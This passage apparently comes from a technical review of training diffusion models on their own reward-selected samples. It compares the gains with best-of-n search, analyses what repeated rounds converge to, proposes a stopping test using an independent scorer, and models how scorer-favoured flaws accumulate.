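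A second possibility is that the network has not fitted the winners at all, in which case the retained fraction is low even on the training prompts. If the reward keeps rising when the developer continues training, the run was too short. A larger adapter or a higher learning rate may help if the reward stalls. Developers often restrict fine-tuning deliberately. To limit overfitting, Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 iterations at a very low learning rate, compared with 500,000 iterations for the original model.

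Gains that come from lucky starting noise are harder to keep. The training set doesn't record the noise that produced each winning image, so the network has to learn to make equally good images from ordinary noise. It can learn features that many winners share, such as a clear subject or a plain background, because it sees thousands of examples. But if an image won because its layout happened to leave room for a fourth dog, the network has only one example of that layout, and the prompt didn't specify it.

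Keeping a list of starting noises that scored well would probably not help much either. Kim and Lee gave two different generators the same starting noises and compared the images on eight statistics, such as brightness and contrast. The correlations averaged only 0.07 in absolute value. A program trained to predict the brightness of one model's images from the starting noise worked somewhat for that model but barely for others. So a noise is good only for a particular model, and fine-tuning changes the model. But two separate generators differ much more than one generator does before and after tuning, so some of the noises could still work well after light fine-tuning.

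The gain may also fail to transfer to new prompts. Dong and colleagues found that at temperature 0.7, the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts. They suggest that the more varied answers at higher temperatures generalise better. That would explain why sampling at 0.7 instead of 1.0 raised the initial best-of-8 reward by 0.93 but the final model's reward by only 0.055.

The last cause is specific to guided image generators. Guidance with scale $s$ multiplies the difference between the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and the one without it, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, by $s$, and the selected images already contain its effect. If training fits only the prediction with the prompt, that prediction moves towards the guided one. Suppose it moves a fraction $a$ of the way while the blank prediction stays put:

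$$\epsilon_c^{\text{new}} - \epsilon_\varnothing \approx \left[1 + a(s-1)\right](\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Sampling the tuned model at the same scale then multiplies the difference by $s$ again, so the effective scale is

$$s_{\text{eff}} \approx s\left[1 + a(s-1)\right]$$

With $s = 5$ and $a = 0.1$, the effective scale is 7. With $a = 1$, it would be 25, far beyond what an ordinary generator can use. The formula is only approximate, because the average direction towards a set of guided images is not exactly the guided prediction. It may still help explain why Black and colleagues' reward-weighted model broke down after one round until they trained the combined prediction.

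A small increase in effective guidance can raise the reward, but a large one damages the images, so this effect can raise or lower the measured fraction of the search gain that fine-tuning keeps. The control run on random candidates would reveal the effect, because those images were also generated with guidance but weren't selected by reward. Testing each model at several guidance scales would show whether the tuned model only needs a lower scale.

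### Image generators compared with search

A more direct comparison on images comes from Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*. They leave the generator $g$ unchanged and train a second network $f$ to improve its starting noise $x_T$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f(x_T,c)\right\|^2 - r\!\left(g(x_T + f(x_T,c),\,c),\,c\right)\right]$$

The first term keeps the adjusted noise close to ordinary noise, and the second rewards high-scoring images. If $f$ varies slowly enough, the first term approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted and the ordinary noise. Passing both through the same fixed generator can't increase that divergence, so keeping the noise close also limits how far the images move from the original model's output. The network $f$ is a low-rank adapter on the generator and adds about one pass to each generation.

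Eyring and colleagues used three generators that produce an image in one to four steps. They trained on about 70,000 prompts with a combination of ImageReward, HPS, PickScore and a CLIP score, and tested on GenEval prompts that did not appear in training. For comparison, they ran best-of-n and ReNO, a search that uses the scorers' gradients to optimise the starting noise of each image separately.

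| Generator | Single samples | With the trained network | Best-of-n | ReNO | Share of best-of-n's gain | Share of ReNO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 73% | 57% |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 56% | 45% |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 | 0.72 | not reported | 0.76 | – | 50% |

The trained network keeps about half of the search gain in far less time. With it, SD-Turbo and SANA-Sprint take about 0.3 seconds per image, while best-of-n takes 10 to 15 seconds and ReNO takes 20 to 30. Because the scores have only two decimals, rounding alone means SANA-Sprint's 56% could be anywhere between 44% and 67%.

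The share of best-of-n's gain that the trained network kept varied widely by skill. On SANA-Sprint, it kept 88% of the gain in counting but only 29% in attaching the right attributes to the right objects, and its score for colours fell from 0.86 to 0.85. On SD-Turbo, the trained network scored 0.14 for placing objects correctly, compared with 0.10 for best-of-n and 0.07 for the original model. Best-of-n can't do much for a skill that the model almost never shows, whereas the trained network learned from the scorers' gradients across many prompts.

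That is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the figures to RAFT. The network never trains on selected images, and it receives the starting noise as an input, so it can adapt to a particular noise in a way the denoising loss does not allow. The training scorers also don't include GenEval, so the fractions measure how much of the gain carries over to a different test.

The training method can matter more than the search. Eyring and colleagues also fine-tuned SANA-Sprint directly with a low-rank adapter and the same scorers. Its one-step GenEval score fell from 0.70 to 0.67, which puts the retained fraction of best-of-n's gain at about −33%. With four steps, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.62 with direct fine-tuning but rose from 0.73 to 0.77 with adjusted noise.

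The fraction of the search gain that fine-tuning keeps can also depend on which quality people judge. Lee and colleagues' raters placed the tuned model's images above the searched images for faithfulness but below them for appearance.

None of these image experiments gives the fraction of the search gain retained after each round. Eyring and colleagues train only once, and Dong and colleagues don't report search scores for their images. A developer who runs several rounds could record this fraction with little extra computation, because the candidates generated for each new round already provide the single-sample and best-of-n averages.

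### Proteins, DNA and molecules

Experiments on biological molecules report searched and trained results side by side more often. They concern diffusion models, but not images.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, propose a method called VIDD, which trains on individual denoising steps instead of finished samples. It works as follows:

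1. Generate complete denoising paths, some with the original model and some with a saved copy of the model in training.
2. From a partly denoised state $x_t$ on a path, let the saved copy take one step to a new state $x_{t-1}$.
3. Predict the finished sample from each of the two states, and score both predictions.
4. Give the step the weight $\exp\left((\hat r_{t-1} - \hat r_t)/\alpha\right)$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, and train the model to make highly weighted steps more likely.
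5. Replace the saved copy with the current model every 5 to 50 updates.

The weight has the same form as one that particle search uses to select which particles to copy, so VIDD in effect trains the model to reproduce the selections such a search would make. Su and colleagues compared VIDD with best-of-n and with ordinary reward-weighted training on samples from the original model. The table gives median rewards, with the retained fraction in brackets. Best-of-n used 32 candidates for the first three tasks and 128 for the two binder tasks.

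| Task | Original model | Best-of-n | Reward-weighted training | VIDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein, share of β-sheet structure | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.48 (205%) | 0.83 (371%) |
| DNA, predicted activity | 0.14 | 1.30 | 1.17 (89%) | 8.28 (702%) |
| Small molecule, docking score | 7.2 | 10.2 | 7.8 (20%) | 9.4 (73%) |
| Protein binder for PD-L1 | 0.085 | 0.265 | 0.160 (42%) | 0.908 (456%) |
| Protein binder for IFNAR2 | 0.061 | 0.223 | 0.093 (19%) | 0.512 (279%) |

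VIDD's fractions can exceed 100% because it makes 1,000 to 10,000 updates and keeps improving the copy of the model it learns from, while the fraction compares the result of this training with a single search at the start. The same comparison gave at most 80% for RAFT, so the fraction means little unless the length of training is reported with it.

The reward-weighted column is closer to a single round, because its samples come only from the original model. Reward-weighted training kept 19% to 42% of the search gain on three tasks. The 89% for DNA is very uncertain, because the tuned score of 1.17 has a reported error of 1.23. The 205% for β-sheets may be partly due to the protein model generating sequences without prompts. Nothing has to transfer to new prompts, and the weights can favour the best samples in the whole pool instead of the best of 32. Training also reduced the proteins' diversity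 from 0.91 to 0.57.

BoKDiff's design is closer to RAFT's. It uses DecompDiff to generate ten candidate molecules for each protein, scores them for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and binding strength, and fine-tunes DecompDiff on the one with the best weighted score. Selecting on drug-likeness alone gave the best results. On 100 new proteins, average drug-likeness rose from 0.45 to 0.48, and the share of molecules that met thresholds on all three measures rose from 24.5% to 26.0%.

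Best-of-10 without training, with equal weights on the three measures, reached a drug-likeness of 0.61, so the tuned model kept about 19% of that gain. The comparison is rough for two reasons. Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues used different weights for the tuned model and the search. Also, selecting the best of ten on drug-likeness alone reached only 0.48, when it should score higher than any selection that also considers other measures. Still, keeping only a fifth of the gain is plausible for a model trained briefly on 128 examples.

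### When training costs less than searching

Whether a partial gain is worth having depends on how many images the developer will deliver. A search costs extra for every image, while training costs a fixed amount. With rounds of DreamSync's size, 10,000 prompts and eight images each, three rounds take 240,000 generations. Best-of-8 takes seven extra generations per delivered image. If the tuned model keeps the whole gain, training pays for itself after

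$$\frac{3 \times 10{,}000 \times 8}{8-1} \approx 34{,}300 \text{ images}$$

A fine-tuned model that keeps less of the search gain should be compared with a smaller search that reaches the same reward. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-2 achieves 40% of best-of-8's gain, so a model that keeps 40% of that gain should be compared with best-of-2. The table gives the break-even point for several fractions of the gain kept, counted over all three rounds.

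| Retained fraction | Search with the same average reward | Generations saved per image | Images before training pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | best-of-2 | 1 | 240,000 |
| 59% | best-of-3 | 2 | 120,000 |
| 72% | best-of-4 | 3 | 80,000 |
| 82% | best-of-5 | 4 | 60,000 |
| 100% | best-of-8 | 7 | 34,300 |

Losing 60% of the gain makes the break-even point seven times as high, because a tuned model with a modest gain is compared with an alternative that takes very little compute.

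The calculation leaves out training, which usually adds little compute. Generating an image in 50 steps with guidance takes 100 passes through the network, while one training update on an image takes about as much compute as three passes. Training on 10,000 selected images ten times in each of three rounds would take as much compute as 9,000 generations, or about 4% of the total. Scoring can add more than training does. For one batch of BoKDiff, generation took about ten hours, scoring four hours and fine-tuning ten minutes. A slow scorer slightly favours fine-tuning, because best-of-8 has to score eight images for each one it delivers, while the tuned model's images don't need scoring.

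Searching over more candidates during training may also add less time than their number suggests. In Dong and colleagues' text experiments, using 32 candidates instead of 8 raised the total time only from 5 to 7.05 hours, partly because the model converged in fewer rounds.

Developers can combine fine-tuning with search by running best-of-n on the tuned model. In the example where training raised the average for single samples from 0.50 to 0.62, if the spread within each prompt stayed the same, best-of-2 from the tuned model would average 0.70, as much as best-of-8 from the original. That would save six generations per image and offset the training after 40,000 images. If training halved the spread, reaching 0.70 would take best-of-5, and offsetting the training would take 80,000 images.

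The gain from searching with an already fine-tuned model varies widely. When Su and colleagues ran best-of-32 on models trained with VIDD, the docking score rose from 9.4 to 12.1, nearly as large a gain as the same search had achieved before training, but the share of β-sheets rose only from 0.83 to 0.84. Singhal and colleagues' figures imply that particle search raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score by 0.71 before preference training and by 0.54 after it.

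## What repeated rounds converge to and when gains stop

Each round searches with the model trained in the previous round. The limit of this process is easiest to see in an ideal case, where training copies the selected images perfectly and keeps the full gain from the search.

### Perfect copying with best-of-n

Let $F$ again be the probability that a single sample from the original model scores at most $r$ on a given prompt. After one round of best-of-n, the new model's single samples follow the distribution of the winners, $F^n$. The second round takes the best of $n$ samples from that model, so its winners follow $(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$. After $t$ rounds,

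$$F_t(r) = F(r)^{\,n^t}$$

If each round of fine-tuning exactly reproduces the best-of-$n$ distribution, $t$ rounds give the same distribution as a single best-of-$N$ from the original model, with $N = n^t$. Three rounds of best-of-8 therefore give the same distribution as one round of best-of-512, although they generate only 24 candidates per prompt.

If the original rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best-of-n formulas give the following values. The last column is the smallest divergence from the reference model that any distribution with the same average reward could have.

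| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent search | Average reward gained | Added by this round | Remaining spread | Divergence from the reference model | Smallest possible divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-8 | 1.42 $\sigma$ | 1.42 $\sigma$ | 0.61 $\sigma$ | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 2 | best-of-64 | 2.34 $\sigma$ | 0.92 $\sigma$ | 0.45 $\sigma$ | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 3 | best-of-512 | 3.04 $\sigma$ | 0.70 $\sigma$ | 0.37 $\sigma$ | 5.24 | 4.63 |

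The third round adds half as much reward as the first, even though nothing was lost in training. Each round narrows the spread of rewards, so selecting the best samples in the next round raises the reward less. Meanwhile, every round after the first adds about 2 to the divergence from the starting model, so each further unit of reward comes with a larger increase in divergence.

Experiments with language models fit this picture. *BOND* (2024) repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own best-of-$n$ answers. With $n$ set to 2 or 4, the reward kept rising over the rounds. When training imitated only the original model's best-of-$N$ answers, with $N$ at 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller $N$. At the same divergence from the reference model, both methods reached essentially the same reward. The formula predicts this, because $t$ rounds of best-of-$n$ give the same distribution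 as one round of best-of-$N$ with $N = n^t$. However, *BOND*'s procedure matches separate rounds only loosely, because the model that generates the best-of-$n$ answers can also be updated as a moving average of the trained model, as *Faster WIND* (2024) points out.

On some prompts, gains can grow over the first few rounds before they shrink. Suppose the scorer is pass-or-fail and the original model satisfies a prompt 1% of the time. With perfect copying, the success rate rises to 8% after one round of best-of-8, 47% after two and 99% after three, so the third round adds the most. A collection with many such prompts could improve slowly at first and then quickly.

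Best-of-n selection also limits how fast any image can become common, because each round multiplies an image's probability by at most $n$. Three rounds of best-of-8 multiply it by at most 512. A kind of picture that the original model draws once in a million attempts would then make up at most about 0.05% of the output, and it couldn't make up most of the output before the seventh round.

### Perfect copying with exponential weights

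Exponential weights at temperature $T$ multiply the model's density by $\exp(r/T)$ in each round, apart from a constant. The factors accumulate:

$$p_t(x_0\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z_t(c)}\,p_0(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(x_0,c)}{T}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the reference model and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the target distribution of particle search with $\lambda = t/T$, so $t$ rounds of weighting maximise the average reward minus $\beta = T/t$ times the divergence from the reference model, where $\beta$ is $1/t$ at $T=1$. Three rounds therefore have the same target as a single penalised run with a third of the one-round penalty, and stopping after fewer rounds works like choosing a stronger penalty. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) proves a similar result for selection, showing that fine-tuning a diffusion model on samples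 that pass a rejection step can maximise reward with a divergence penalty on the finished images.

For normally distributed rewards, exponential weights raise the average by the same amount each round and leave the spread unchanged. If the first round gains 1.42 $\sigma$, the second brings the total to 2.85 $\sigma$ and the third to 4.27 $\sigma$, while the divergence grows from 1.01 to 4.05 and then 9.12. In practice the gains would slow down here too, because real scorers often have a top score, which a normal distribution lacks. Weighting eight candidates for a prompt also can't give a higher average reward than picking the best of the eight.

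### Where the loop ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when the rounds continue indefinitely. They were interested in the web, where people generate several pictures with a service such as Midjourney, publish their favourite, and so supply training data for later models. In their model of this process, a user sees $K$ independent samples and picks image $k$ with probability

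$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

The best image is the most likely to be chosen, but it isn't always chosen. The next model trains only on the chosen images. As $K$ grows, one round approaches exponential weighting with $T=1$.

Their central result is a lower limit on each round's gain. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward that the initial model can reach. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

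A few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. Write $y_i = e^{r(x_i)}$ for the $K$ candidates and $\bar y$ for their average. The expected value of $y$ for the chosen image is

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i^2}{\sum_i y_i} = \bar y + \frac{1}{K\bar y}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2$$

The average $\bar y$ is at most $e^{r_*}$, and the expected sum of squares is $(K-1)$ times the variance. Substituting these into the second term gives the inequality.

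The bound guarantees a larger gain when rewards vary more among the images for a prompt. Suppose half the images for a prompt score 1 and half score 0, and the user chooses among eight. The average of $e^r$ is then 1.86, and the next round raises it by at least 0.24. Once 95% of the images score 1, the guaranteed rise is only 0.045.

The average of $e^r$ can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the total gain over all rounds is finite. Each round gains at least a fixed multiple of its variance, so the variances also have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero. The model ends up generating only images with nearly the same reward, which Ferbach and colleagues prove is the highest reward the initial model could reach.

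A further theorem shows that if the initial model has a positive chance of hitting the top score exactly, the loop converges to the initial model's distribution restricted to the top-scoring images. With a yes-or-no scorer for "a dog on a lawn", the final model would draw every kind of dog on a lawn that the original drew, in the original proportions. A scorer with very fine grades may give the top score to only one picture, so coarse scores leave more variety at the end, though they are less informative in early rounds.

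Fan and colleagues reach the extreme version of this result for reward-weighted training. If every round fits the weighted loss perfectly, the distribution after $N$ rounds is

$$q_N(x_0) = \frac{w(x_0)^N\,q(x_0)}{Z_N}$$

where $q$ is the initial distribution. When the weight is positive everywhere and has its maximum at a single image, $q_N$ shrinks to that image alone as $N$ grows. They call this policy collapse.

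The weights determine how quickly the model would collapse. Suppose half of a model's images for a prompt share one composition that scores 0.8, and 1% share another that scores 0.9. If the reward itself is the weight, the ratio of the rarer composition to the common one grows by a factor of $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ per round, and the rarer one overtakes the common one in the 34th round. With exponential weights at $T=0.1$, the factor is 2.72 and the rarer one overtakes in the fourth round. If no other images score 0.9 or higher, best-of-8 selection brings the rarer composition to 47% of the output after two rounds and 99% after three.

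Both analyses assume that the model can represent any distribution and learns it exactly, which requires unlimited samples in each round. They also leave out the prompt, and although one can apply them to each prompt separately, a real network shares its weights across prompts, so training on one prompt changes the images for others. This can limit the collapse. It can also let the model generate things it never generated for a prompt before, which the theorems rule out.

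Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on a small flow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 through simulated choices and retrained the model on them. When the reward was a classifier's probability for "airplane", the average reward rose in every round and the output collapsed to airplanes.

In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top predicted class. This reward doesn't explicitly favor any class, yet the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident on some classes than on others. In text-to-image training, the prompt fixes the subject, so a model trained on many prompts would still draw frogs when asked for frogs. But the same narrowing could affect whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the pose or the background.

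### Why gains stop earlier

In practice, gains stop long before these limits. Dong and colleagues ran RAFT on their text model until the reward oscillated around a fixed level for three rounds in a row. This took about 15 to 18 rounds with 8 candidates per prompt and 10 to 12 with 16 or 32.

The formula for perfect copying gets the relative speed about right. Since $32 = 8^{5/3}$, a loop with 32 candidates should need three fifths as many rounds as one with 8 to reach the same $N$, or about 9 to 11 rounds. This may be a coincidence, because the runs did not end at the same reward. The formula greatly overestimates the size of the gain, however. Fifteen perfect rounds of best-of-8 would equal one best-of-35-trillion, but the final model didn't even match the original model's best-of-8. The prompts had not run out either, since each round drew 2,048 and 18 rounds used fewer than half of the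 82,147 available.

Imperfect copying explains part of the difference. Suppose that after each round, the model draws half of its images from the winners' distribution and half from the old one. With normal rewards and best-of-8, the first round gains 0.71 $\sigma$ instead of 1.42 $\sigma$. The old images keep the spread wide, so the second search gains 1.39 $\sigma$, almost as much as the first, and the second round adds 0.69 $\sigma$. Partial copying therefore makes progress slower but steadier. By itself, it can explain why a loop stops only if the copied share falls from round to round. That could happen if the network has already learned what the winners had in common and the remaining differences between winners and losers come from lucky noise.

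Candidates can also become similar faster than they improve. Ideally, the spread in reward shrinks because poor images disappear, but a network that trains many times on a small set of winners may instead repeat their compositions, good or mediocre. If the spread for a prompt falls to a fifth of its original value $\sigma$, picking the best of 8 candidates gains only about 0.28 $\sigma$ over the average reward, whatever that average is.

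The search gain also shrinks when most samples score near the scorer's maximum, because the scorer no longer separates images that may still differ a great deal in quality. With a pass-or-fail scorer, best-of-8 raises the success rate most when about a quarter of single samples pass, from 26% to 91%. When 90% of single samples already pass, it can add at most 10 points.

Prompts that never produce a passing image contribute nothing in any round. A model that copied its selected images perfectly would solve a prompt with a 1% success rate in three rounds if it had unlimited samples. With only eight candidates per prompt, most such prompts have no passing image to copy in the first round. DreamSync stopped after three rounds because its gains were shrinking, and roughly 70% of its prompts still had no passing image at the end.

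The average score over all prompts can therefore level off while some prompts have reached the scorer's ceiling and others have yet to produce a sample worth training on.

### Three rounds on newer image models

More recently, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested repeated rounds in *Arena-T2I Hard*. Using prompts that people had submitted to a public website for comparing image generators, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with either a loop modelled on DreamSync or reinforcement learning with a variant of Flow-GRPO.

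Both methods used the same two scorers. PickScore mainly measured appearance. To measure faithfulness, a language model split each prompt into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answered them for each image. Questions depended on one another, so if an image had no cat, the question about the cat's colour also counted as failed.

One round of the DreamSync-style loop went as follows:

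1. Generate eight candidates for each of 10,000 prompts.
2. Discard every candidate that falls below the round's median on either scorer.
3. For each prompt, keep the most faithful of the remaining candidates, using PickScore to break ties. Leave out prompts with no remaining candidates.
4. Train a low-rank adapter on the kept images for 1,000 steps with 256 images per step, starting from the previous round's adapter.

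The medians rise as the model improves, so this filter stays selective in later rounds, whereas a fixed threshold lets more and more images through. Like DreamSync's thresholds, though, this filter favours short prompts, so the training set probably contained too few long prompts with many requirements.

The benchmark the paper is named after has 310 such prompts, chosen for their length, with an average of about 30 questions each. DPG-Bench is an older and easier set of 1,065 prompts. The scores are the share of questions to which a separate vision-language model answered yes.

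| Model | Training | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | none | 0.328 | 0.894 |
| | DreamSync-style, second round | 0.351 | 0.891 |
| | reinforcement learning | 0.405 | 0.915 |
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.446 | 0.902 |
| | DreamSync-style, third round | 0.492 | 0.918 |
| | reinforcement learning | 0.529 | 0.935 |

On the hard prompts, the loop achieved 30% of reinforcement learning's improvement on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 55% on FLUX. On the easier set, it did not improve Stable Diffusion 3.5.

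Ban and colleagues ran three rounds on both models but report only the second-round checkpoint for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the third-round checkpoint for FLUX. They don't explain the choice or give scores for the other rounds. If they chose the best-performing checkpoints, the third round did not help Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first round is a single pass of selection from eight candidates, so without its score one can't tell how much the repetition contributed.

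The loop did worse in human votes than on the benchmark. Voters compared pairs of images from the versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a broader sample of prompts. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model to the untrained model in 55.9% of 760 votes, and to the loop's DreamSync-style model in 64.9% of 211 votes. They didn't compare the loop's model directly with the untrained one. But since the reinforcement-learning model won a larger share of votes against the loop's model, the loop may have made the images less attractive overall while improving their score on the hard prompts.

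The selection rule is one possible explanation. Above the median, appearance mattered only in ties, so a slightly more faithful image always beat a much better-looking one. This fits the automatic judge's verdicts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it preferred reinforcement learning to the loop 74.2% of the time for appearance and 63.7% for faithfulness. Overtraining may also explain the result. Each round trained the network on 256,000 images drawn from at most 10,000 different ones, so each was used at least 25 times, compared with twice for each selected answer in the RAFT text runs.

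Reinforcement learning had advantages beyond its loss function. It generated 24 images per prompt, trained on below-average images as well as good ones, and generated new images far more than three times. The results suggest that three large rounds are a poor use of effort on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but given these advantages, they don't show that repeated fine-tuning on selected images must fall this far behind.

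### A stopping test

Dong and colleagues' rule is to stop when the reward levels off. This rule can't detect over-optimisation. It also doesn't identify the cause of a plateau, and some plateaus are worth trying to fix.

A better test measures what the next round would have to copy. Set aside a few hundred prompts that never enter the training set. After each round, generate $n$ candidates for each of them with the current model and score every image twice, with the training scorer $r$ and with an independent scorer $s$ that plays no part in selection. For each prompt $c$, let $x_c^*$ be the candidate with the highest $r$. Two gaps then summarise the model's state:

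$$G_r = \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[r(x_c^*,c) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x_{c,j},c)\right], \qquad G_s = \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[s(x_c^*,c) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(x_{c,j},c)\right]$$

$G_r$ is the remaining gain from search. $G_s$, measured on the same winners, is the part of that gain that also appears on the independent scorer. Comparing the averages over all candidates with those from the last round also shows how much single samples have improved on each scorer.

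| Result on the held-out prompts | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both gaps clearly positive, single samples improving on both scorers | the loop is working | run another round |
| Both gaps clearly positive, single samples no longer improving | training doesn't copy the winners, or the gain doesn't transfer to new prompts | change the training step or add prompts |
| $G_r$ close to zero | the candidates have become alike, or the scorer has reached its ceiling | look at the candidates, then stop or change the scorer or prompts |
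| $G_r$ clearly positive, $G_s$ zero or negative | the search mostly finds the training scorer's mistakes | stop |
| Single samples improving on $r$ but getting worse on $s$ | over-optimisation | return to an earlier checkpoint |

The fourth case is the most useful, because it gives a warning before the next round of training has done any harm.

With 500 prompts and eight candidates each, the test takes 4,000 generations, or 5% of a round the size of DreamSync's. In the running example, where single samples vary by about 0.14 within a prompt, the standard error would be about 0.003 both for $G_r$ and for the change in the single-sample average from one round to the next, so a change of 0.01 would be fairly clear. It is sensible to keep the test prompts and settings fixed and to look at easy and hard prompts separately, since the hard ones may start to improve only after the easy ones have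 stopped.

Multiplying $G_r$ by the fraction of search gain that the last round retained also gives an estimate of the next round's rise. If $G_r$ is 0.15 and the last round retained 40% of its search gain, another round should add about 0.06. This estimate will often be too high, because the retained fraction may fall as well.

Evaluation with an independent scorer has precedents. *SPROUT* (2026), which studies how to choose prompts for repeated training of image generators, plots each model's progress on prompts outside the training pool. It scores the images with a benchmark's reward model or with one held out from training. Finding a truly independent scorer is difficult, however. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on four preference scorers at once, and their automatic judge preferred the result to the original model only 38.2% of the time. They attribute this to a bias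 towards attractive images that all four scorers share. If the training scorer learned from people's choices between pictures, a program that answers specific questions about the image is probably a better check than another scorer of the same kind.

An independent scorer also becomes less independent once a developer uses it to choose among many checkpoints. Waiting for two poor rounds before stopping makes the decision less sensitive to noise. Human ratings of the final model, or a third scorer, can then confirm the decision.

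The test assumes that users will generate one image per prompt. If they also run a search, the best stopping point comes earlier, because each round removes some of the variety that the search depends on. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a different approach for that case, which trains the model to produce good candidates for best-of-N and still applies best-of-N after training. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and it keeps more variety when $N$ is larger.

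## Whether artifacts accumulate across rounds

When the loop runs for several rounds, each model trains on images the previous model generated. A flaw in those images can spread if flawed images score higher than clean ones, because selection then favours them. Even if they don't score higher, the next model may learn the flaw because it is in the training set.

### How selection changes the share of flawed images

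Take one prompt, and let $f$ be the share of the model's images that have a particular flaw, such as a hand with six fingers. Suppose the selection rule gives flawed images an average weight $\bar w_{\text{flawed}}$ and clean ones an average weight $\bar w_{\text{clean}}$. A model that copies the weighted images perfectly will then produce a flawed share of

$$f' = \frac{f\,\bar w_{\text{flawed}}}{f\,\bar w_{\text{flawed}} + (1-f)\,\bar w_{\text{clean}}}$$

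The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the flawed share divided by the clean share:

$$\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \rho\,\frac{f}{1-f}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\bar w_{\text{flawed}}}{\bar w_{\text{clean}}}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the flaw by $\rho$, which is above 1 if flawed images tend to score higher, below 1 if they tend to score lower, and 1 if the flaw is unrelated to the score. The table follows a flaw that starts in 2% of the images, assuming $\rho$ stays the same.

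| Ratio | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 7.5% | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

With exponential weights, a flaw that adds $b$ to the score multiplies the odds that an image is flawed by $e^{b/T}$ in every round, provided the flawed images are otherwise like the clean ones. At $T = 0.1$, a scoring error of only 0.07 doubles the odds each round.

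With best-of-8 and normally distributed rewards, a bonus of about 0.55 standard deviations doubles a rare flaw's odds in the first round. Its odds grow by a smaller factor in later rounds because the search gain shrinks, so the flaw's share rises from 2% to about 4%, 6% and 9% over three rounds. A flaw that always gets the top score spreads much faster, reaching 15% after one round of best-of-8, 73% after two and nearly 100% after three.

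Artifacts accumulate more slowly when each model copies the selected images imperfectly. If each new model draws half its images from the selected distribution and half from the old one, a flaw with a ratio of 2 reaches about 6% after three rounds, compared with 14% under perfect copying. However, the network more easily learns features that many selected images share than layouts that appear only once. Training may therefore keep more of a flaw like over-saturation than of the improvements that selection was meant to pass on.

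Many artifacts are matters of degree, and for these it makes more sense to follow an average. Let $y$ be a measurable property such as colour saturation, with standard deviation $\sigma_y$ among the images for a prompt. If $y$ rises with the reward along a straight line, selection moves its average by

$$\Delta y = \text{corr}(y, r)\,\sigma_y\,g$$

where $g$ is the search gain in standard deviations of the reward. Three perfectly copied rounds of best-of-8 gain 3.04 standard deviations, so a correlation of only 0.1 would raise saturation by 0.3 of its own standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.3, it would rise by 0.9.

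### Rewarded, penalised and ignored flaws

Some scorers probably reward over-saturated colour. Lee and colleagues suspected that images with strong colours had high scores in their training set. A newer scorer, HPSv2 (a later version of the Human Preference Score), also sometimes gave very high scores to poor images in the 2025 run, described earlier, that trained on the 2,000 lowest-scoring prompts. That run used the scorer's gradient, which can push a model towards images it would not otherwise generate. In selected-sample training, a high-scoring poor image must appear among the candidates before its flaws can spread.

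A penalised flaw can fade quickly. In *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to draw whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. ImageReward gave those pictures low scores. After reinforcement learning on this prompt, the model drew flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Selection should have a similar effect as long as some of the candidates show flowers.

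Flaws that the scorer ignores are harder to predict, because selection favours any flaw that correlates with high scores, even if the flaw doesn't cause them. For example, a scorer may ignore hands but prefer portraits to distant figures. If the model's portraits more often have visible extra fingers, selection will favour extra fingers too.

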